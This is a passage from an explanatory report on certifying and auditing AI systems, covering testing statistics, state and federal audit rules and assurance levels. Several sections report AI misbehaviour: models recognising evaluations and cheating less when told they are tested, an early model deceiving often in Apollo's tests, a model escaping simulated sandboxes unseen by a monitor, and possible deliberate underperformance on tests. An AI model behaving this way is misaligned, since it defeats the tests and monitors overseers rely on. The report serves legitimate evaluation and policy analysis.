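The UK AI Security Institute tests both. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute had evaluated more than 30 models since 2023 and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Some safeguards had become much harder to beat, however. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Developers can fix the faults these tests find before release, but the institute has no power to stop a release if they don't.

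President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a more formal American process, which is also voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

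News reports, including O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), tended to describe this as 30 days before public release. But if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government's 30 days end on 1 March, two months before the public release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

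The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that description is right, because the administration had still not published the detailed framework in October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, which stay under their developers' control, but not open ones, which anyone can download. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review and does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Excluding open models leaves a considerable gap, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

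Critics have focused on the NSA's role. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, because they already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

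These government tests may well find dangerous capabilities, but they are not certification. The agencies issue no public statement that a model meets a standard, and the standard is secret. A bank choosing a model for its loan agent could not learn from the process whether the model had passed or even whether anyone had tested it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would address risks that a check before public release can miss, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it.

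David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Resident evaluators and a two-month wait would burden a new company more than an established one. Whether the plan favored established companies would depend on where the law set its threshold. A threshold that covered only a handful of the richest developers would spare start-ups, but if it stayed fixed while computing became cheaper, more small companies would cross it each year. Sacks's objection doesn't address whether the tests would find anything.

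### Certificates that buyers ask for

Buyers can require certification even where no law does. A bank may refuse to sign a contract for an AI loan agent until the vendor produces a certificate. A vendor that sells to many banks may find it cheaper to obtain one certificate than to answer each bank's questions separately.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known standard for this purpose. A certifier checks whether the vendor has an AI policy, has made particular people responsible for it, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects the problems it finds. The vendor also lists which of the standard's suggested controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, an American assessment firm, though this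 did not mean that Schellman had found Anthropic's model Claude to be safe.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they must plan an audit. Accreditation bodies can use it when they examine certifiers. The standard makes it easier for the bank to compare certificates from different vendors.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to what the bank wants to know. Testers try to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing a customer's data or inventing an answer. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it an interest in selling certificates but also a reason to want accurate tests. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC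 2, an accountant's examination of how a service company protects its systems and data. The combined offering includes new tests every quarter.

| | What someone checks | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | How an organisation manages its AI | How often a particular system makes mistakes, or any part of the company outside the certificate's scope |
| **ISO/IEC 42006** | Whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | The AI company and its products |
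| **SOC 2** | A service company's controls over its systems and data | Whether the agent gives correct or fair answers |
| **AIUC-1** | An agent's behaviour in tests, and the safeguards around it | How the bank's own staff use the agent, and changes the vendor makes between tests |

Quarterly testing is better than a yearly audit, but it still leaves long gaps between tests. If the vendor changes the model ten days after a test and the new model misquotes rates, the agent could give customers wrong rates for about 80 days before the next test.

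The bank also needs to know who checked the system. On 29 September 2026, several large AI companies and the White House agreed to an accord under which developers would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the accord does leave these matters open. A firm that helped design a developer's safeguards could later assess them, and a developer could choose the least demanding assessor.

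### Is there anything to certify against?

Sceptics of certification mainly object that a certificate needs a standard and AI has few good ones. The UK government largely agreed in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Britain had an estimated 524 companies selling AI assurance, but the government could not tell how good their services were. Some certificates of competence for AI assurers existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of them. The government considered certifying the processes that assurers use, such as a bias audit, and accrediting the firms themselves. It judged the market too immature for either, and warned that certifying processes could suggest a consensus that did not exist. It decided to begin with individual assurers, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills they need, and left certification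 of AI products out of the plan.

Research on auditing gives the objection more support. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of whole AI systems, which examine how a model works with its data, its users or other software. The 58 documents proposed more than 28 kinds of audit, aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5 per cent, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly two-thirds proposed or described a method without applying an existing one, and almost three-quarters used an internal approach. Some papers claimed to audit a system but reported only the accuracy of the model inside it. An audit of the loan agent would have the same gap if it tested the language model but never checked whether the agent retrieves the right rate sheet.

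The 5 per cent figure covers only academic writing on one type of audit, not the checks that companies pay for. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and excluded the standards of ISO and the engineers' body IEEE. The figure does show that researchers had not settled on a common way to audit a complete AI system by the time of the searches. A certifier who wants to judge the system as well as the company's management still has to choose or invent much of the test.

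Local Law 144 is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the city gave auditors an exact formula to measure against from the first day. The law worked poorly because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city hardly checked. A better standard would not have fixed either problem. The sceptics are right that a formula can lead auditors to measure what is easy, since the impact ratio ignores whether the tool picks good employees. But a formula can also expose a serious fault before anyone sues, as it did for the Black women in the example.

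The EU has chosen to wait for its standards, and the cost of the 16-month delay depends on how carefully makers would have checked their own systems. Suppose the biased hiring tool from the earlier example is on sale in Europe and does the same $5 million of harm to applicants every year. If its maker would have found and fixed the bias under the original timetable, the delay costs applicants about $6.7 million for that tool alone. The delay costs them nothing if the maker would have signed the declaration without checking carefully, because Article 43 doesn't require anyone else to check the tool.

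## How much tests before deployment can prove

Even careful testing before a provider signs a declaration has a limit, whether the provider or an outside assessor does it. Tests that find no failures can show that the failure rate is below a certain level, but showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of tests.

Suppose a laboratory sends the loan agent *n* enquiries and every quote is right. Assume that each enquiry has the same chance *p* of producing a wrong quote, that no enquiry affects another, and that the enquiries resemble those that customers will send. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The laboratory wants the largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

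(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials alone cannot establish that.

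| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 60,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A laboratory needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a system's failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. A system that meets this standard and is used 100 million times a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

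This may be affordable for the loan agent. If an automated enquiry costs one cent, 3 million cost $30,000. But suppose a system has 100 million uses a day, its failure would be a catastrophe, and society will accept at most one such failure in ten years. The tester then needs about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure, which would cost $11 billion at the same price and equal 30 years of normal use.

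### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Engineers testing one such computer would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

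The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that if a critical system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

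Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini reported data from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time until the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from one experimental program to meet the standard for flight, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

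*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need less than seven weeks, but putting that many cars on public roads would in effect be deployment.

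A laboratory can test AI software faster than cars or aircraft because it can run thousands of copies at once, much faster than customers would use them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in use, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could check it to the aviation standard in about 16 months.

Faster testing makes other weaknesses in the tests matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts now concerned the simulation and the method of judging whether each answer was right. For the loan agent, that method might be a program that compares each quoted rate with the rate sheet. If the agent says "4.9 per cent" and omits that the rate rises after a year, the program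 marks the answer correct, so even three million passes would not reveal the omission.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The 3/*n* limit applies only if the test enquiries resemble real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of customers ask about joint loans with a relative abroad, and the laboratory's scripts contain no such enquiry. If the agent gets half of those wrong, its failure rate in use is one in 200, even if it passed millions of scripted enquiries. Engineers can often test a bridge at its heaviest load and infer that it will hold lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini explained that engineers cannot make the same inference about software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that nobody would think to look for.

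Users also change their behaviour in response to the system. Ordinary customers might trigger a fault once in 10 million enquiries. But if someone posts online a sentence that makes the agent offer interest-free loans, and 10,000 people try it the next day, the failure rate rises enormously even though the agent has not changed. The failure rate over ordinary requests matters little for a safeguard against misuse, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

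A deployer's additions also matter, because a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. No number of clean trials of the model alone can establish a failure rate for the loan agent, which also relies on a rate sheet and customer records.

Even a repair can invalidate earlier test results, because it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. If the vendor replaces the model, the count of trials without failure restarts at zero, unless the vendor can show that the new model could not affect the result. The vendor could afford to repeat the loan agent's tests for every version at $30,000 a round, but it could not have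 experts spend weeks trying to defeat a safeguard each time.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives further figures.

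A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. To look for an effect on the model's choices, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

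*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main comparison uses a single task. Still, if an auditor's test gives the model the same hint, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of how often it cheats with the hint, not how often it cheats without it.

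OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and a wrong description moved them the opposite way from a correct one. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

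When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results may look better or worse than its behavior in real use, so an auditor cannot correct for this by assuming that every model is hiding something. The best remedy is to compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but few or no such records exist before a first release.

### What tests can find

Finding a common fault takes far fewer trials than showing that a fault is rare. A test of 50 runs has a 99.5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears in one run in ten, but will almost certainly miss one that appears in one run in a million.

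Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version. In scenarios where deceit would serve the model's goals, this version deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report on the model. It reported that it had largely fixed an underlying problem, the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and released a later version. Anthropic's own tests had revealed the same problem, so the change was not due to Apollo alone. But Apollo found a serious fault in time for the developer to fix it, without an agreed standard or an earlier disaster to learn from.

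Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to interpret when the model fails them, because a different tester might have got more out of it. When the model passes, the tests may be too easy to show the limits of its abilities. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from the available evidence that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, based on tests, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. A certificate that presented these informed opinions as guarantees would misrepresent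 them.

### Evidence beyond counting failures

A certifier can avoid some statistical testing if the vendor designs the system so that certain failures cannot happen. For example, the vendor could let the model write everything in the loan agent's answers except the interest rate, which ordinary code would copy from the rate sheet. The certifier could then check the code against every row of the sheet instead of running millions of test conversations. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommended this approach for aircraft, arguing that mathematical proof is practical only if engineers design a system with proof in mind. For the loan agent, the proof would cover only the displayed rate, and the model could still describe an introductory rate as permanent.

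Design limits are less certain if they depend on containing a capable model. AISI asked models to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, while earlier models managed less than 15 per cent. The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A certifier who relied on a monitor would need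 to retest it with each stronger model.

Hazard analysis helps a certifier decide which limits and tests matter. Analysts list the harms a system could cause, trace each harm to its possible causes, and look for a safeguard against every cause. The loan agent might give a wrong quote because its rate sheet is outdated, it misread the question or a customer tricked it. Each cause needs a different safeguard, and a laboratory that sent only honest enquiries would not discover that customers could trick the agent. The method depends on the analysts' imagination, though they can also draw on failures of older loan software and human staff.

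A **safety case** uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim rests on evidence or on narrower claims, so a reviewer can see which claims are weak. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, so that the claim does not depend on how well a prescribed development method works. Producing this evidence is more demanding than earning a certificate for good management. Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on prescribed methods, saying that even engineers who used the same safety standard could not agree on how much reliability its recommended practices delivered.

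Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is structured much like a safety case. One part argues that misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, are unlikely to cause harm. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that existing safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An outside reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which makes this format much more useful than a single verdict of "low risk".

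A long argument can inspire too much confidence. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all eight are. A good safety case has some claims that back up others, so that one mistake does not defeat the whole argument. But if all the claims rely on tests that the model can recognise as tests, they may all fail together.

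### Release in stages

A company can also gather evidence by releasing a system to a few users before offering it to everyone. If the bank's first customers make 10,000 enquiries without a wrong quote, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the bank then expects 100,000 enquiries in the next stage, it should be prepared for as many as 30 wrong quotes. Before going further, it can decide whether it could find and correct that many. This works only if someone would notice a failure, and people seldom notice the failures of a biased hiring tool.

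Early users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has stronger safeguards than Mythos in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. Vetting reduces the danger from Mythos, but months of good behaviour by vetted users would reveal little about what criminals could do with it.

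Staged release suits failures that a company can correct after a few cases, but it cannot show that the rate is acceptably low for a failure that might kill a million people the first time it happens. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that society might accept a looser safety requirement early in a system's life, but they wanted people to make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk. They objected to engineers who concluded that certifying without proof was fine because nobody could prove the required reliability.

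### What a certificate can claim

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers make explicit claims, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the loan agent, a certifier could sign this claim: "Version 3.1, connected to this bank's rate sheet, misquotes the rate in fewer than one in 100,000 enquiries like those customers sent in the March trial, with 95 per cent confidence." To support it, the certifier would need 300,000 tests drawn from such enquiries, with no misquotes, and a sound method of marking the answers. The certificate would not cover version 3.2, or customers who set out to trick the agent.

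A certifier could state, for example, that a named team of biologists and security experts spent 500 hours trying to get a particular version of a frontier model to help them make a biological weapon, and describe how far they got. It could not honestly certify that the model will never give anyone such help, because attackers will try methods that the testers did not, and even one success could be too many. A government deciding whether to allow the release would still have to judge whether 500 hours was enough.

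## Repeated audits of developers while their systems are in use

A frontier developer keeps changing its models after release, and its staff work with newer, unreleased models. An auditor who examined the company in March may know little about what it is running in December. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will therefore require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028.

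### What Illinois requires

The Act's audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains such a model with investors' money is exempt until its revenue passes that threshold. A bank that uses a loan agent has no audit duty either, although the developer of the agent's underlying model may have one.

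From 1 January 2028 each covered company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the Act, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

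The framework must cover ten subjects, including the abilities the company treats as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company sets its own danger thresholds.

The audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Since few such standards deal with frontier models, the first auditors will probably borrow from accounting and cybersecurity.

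The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but would also make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part.

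Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact what they see, so they might never read the auditor's full findings.

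### What the yearly audit would catch

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. The developer releases six models in 2028. Early in 2029 the auditor compares the release dates with the test records and finds that one model went on sale nine days before its test ended, because a competitor had just launched a similar product. The auditor reports a material deviation, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if the company has broken the Act before.

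Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without access to the company's records, and the developer has a reason to wait for the next test if it knows it might be found out. But customers may have used the model for eight months by then. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test the model. If the developer had promised only to "consider biological risks" in its framework, it could have released the model on the same day without breaking its promise.

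The audit requires some judgment, because the auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the Act, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company tells the public that a risk is low while its internal results suggest otherwise, an auditor who has seen both should report the mismatch. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

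No company needs to pass an audit before releasing a model, so a company could release its next model even right after a highly critical audit. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its own risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did. From 1 January 2027, a covered company must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its safety results.

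The financial penalty is also small. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and most frontier developers take in far more. A published finding that a developer broke its own safety promises may worry its customers and insurers more than the fine worries the developer.

### California approves auditors but requires no audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations.

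The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state. StateScoop's reference to California's "new audit requirements" is therefore misleading for SB 813.

SB 813 instead gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors may apply, what qualifies them and when they should lose their designation. The agency must consider reasons for removal including conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods for the agency to consider. Once designated, auditors must report each year on their methods and any funding changes that could affect their independence. As in Illinois, the company they assess may pay them, but the payment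 terms may not depend on the result.

This is close to accreditation, since the state examines the auditor, who then examines the AI system. It could make voluntary audits more useful to buyers, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must consult working groups on its criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but they would be helping to choose the people who may later audit their employers.

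The two states' rules could complement each other. Illinois requires audits but keeps no list of competent auditors, while California will designate auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. A developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit and cite the designation as evidence of competence. But California's criteria are due by the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has designated anyone.

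### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made promises but no law requires them to keep them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord describes four layers of checking:

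1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

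The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their financial controls, and it lets the outside auditor report to someone other than the managers under review. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord probably would not substitute for the Illinois audit either. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits.

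The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

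This order is odd because the companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Auditors could use that time to plan their work, but any who helped write the standards would later be judging a company against rules they had helped choose.

The accord still leaves open who counts as a qualified, independent auditor. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, has criticised this gap. An evaluator could agree to examine only a few safeguards, report that they work, and leave customers thinking the whole system had passed. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, also calls for rules, partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones on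 price.

Requiring accreditation might exclude research groups that know frontier models better, though Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. Basic rules on independence can be short. Illinois banned financial interests and result-based fees in two sentences, and the accord could have done the same.

Companies can fill the gap voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But if each company defines independence for itself, the one with the weakest definition can still say it has hired an independent auditor.

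### How much the auditor has to take on trust

Two independent, competent auditors may deserve very different amounts of confidence if one saw only what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor can see | How far the auditor relies on the company's statements | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
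| **AAL-1** | Limited non-public information about particular systems, for a fixed period | Heavily | Feasible now. This was about the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. |
| **AAL-2** | More internal information, about the company's management as well as its systems | Less, because the auditor checks important statements against other evidence | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
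| **AAL-3** | Deeper access over a much longer period | Little | Not yet feasible; it needs new methods and organisations |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous access, with evidence that the company could not easily fake | Not at all, because the auditor allows for deliberate deception | Not yet feasible; it needs substantial research |

A developer might claim that no employee can copy its most capable model without a colleague's approval. At the first level, an auditor might read the security policy and ask the head of security whether staff follow it. At the second, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare a sample of access logs with the approvals. At the third, the auditor could collect the logs directly all year. At the fourth, the auditor would have to consider that the company might have altered the logs or kept a copy of the model on undisclosed computers. Brundage and colleagues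 envision the fourth level for uses such as a treaty between rival countries, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

The levels rate the audit rather than the company. A second-level audit that found a developer's safeguards terrible would be more informative than a first-level audit that found nothing wrong. Illinois gives auditors enough access to documents to do much of what the second level requires, but an auditor who did less could still satisfy the Act. If Illinois reports stated their assurance level, readers would not have to infer it from the description of methods.

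### Findings that lapse when the system changes

A yearly audit also goes out of date at an unpredictable speed. A company's reporting lines may stay the same for three years while its main model changes every two months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to attach **validity conditions** to each finding, which are facts that must stay true for the finding to hold. When one stops being true, the finding lapses until someone checks again. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

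Suppose an auditor finishes a review on 1 March and the developer replaces its model on 1 May:

| Finding on 1 March | Validity condition | After the update on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives beginners little help in making a pathogen. | It scores below 20 per cent on a fixed set of laboratory problems. | The new model scores 31 per cent, so the finding lapses. |
| The misuse filter stops nearly all known attacks. | It blocks at least 99 per cent of a test set that the auditor reruns every day. | It blocks 99.4 per cent, so the finding stands. |
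| The safety team can stop a release. | The written procedure and the team's reporting line do not change. | Neither has changed, so the finding stands. |

Under an ordinary yearly audit, the developer could cite the first finding until the following 1 March, 304 days after it stopped being true. With validity conditions, the developer would have to stop citing it on 1 May. If the auditor then took three weeks to examine the new model, customers would have no current finding during that time. The auditor would not need to repeat the other two checks.

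A lapse means only that the old evidence no longer supports the claim. The new model might not be dangerous, since the laboratory problems might be a poor guide to real pathogens, or the new filter might make the extra knowledge hard to reach. The developer could keep selling the model unless a law or contract tied its sale to a valid finding.

Choosing the conditions that cancel a finding is the hard part. If they are too loose, a finding can remain in force when it is no longer reliable. The third finding would remain even if the chief executive had told staff that stopping a release would end their career. The first would remain if the new model scored 18 per cent because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. If the conditions are too strict, every small repair will cancel a finding, and customers will learn to ignore cancellations. Someone must also watch for changes.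 If the developer reports its own changes, the auditor again has to trust the developer. Automated monitoring needs a permanent connection to systems that the developer may not want outsiders to enter.

An audit that expires after a year has the same problems, and they go unaddressed until the next audit. The EU's rule on substantial modifications works in a similar way, though the provider usually decides whether one has occurred. Illinois has no equivalent rule for its audits. A developer must publish new risk summaries when it releases a substantially modified model, but the old audit report stays on its website with nothing to show which findings still apply.

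### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a repeated outside audit of a frontier developer. METR's *Updates* list reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

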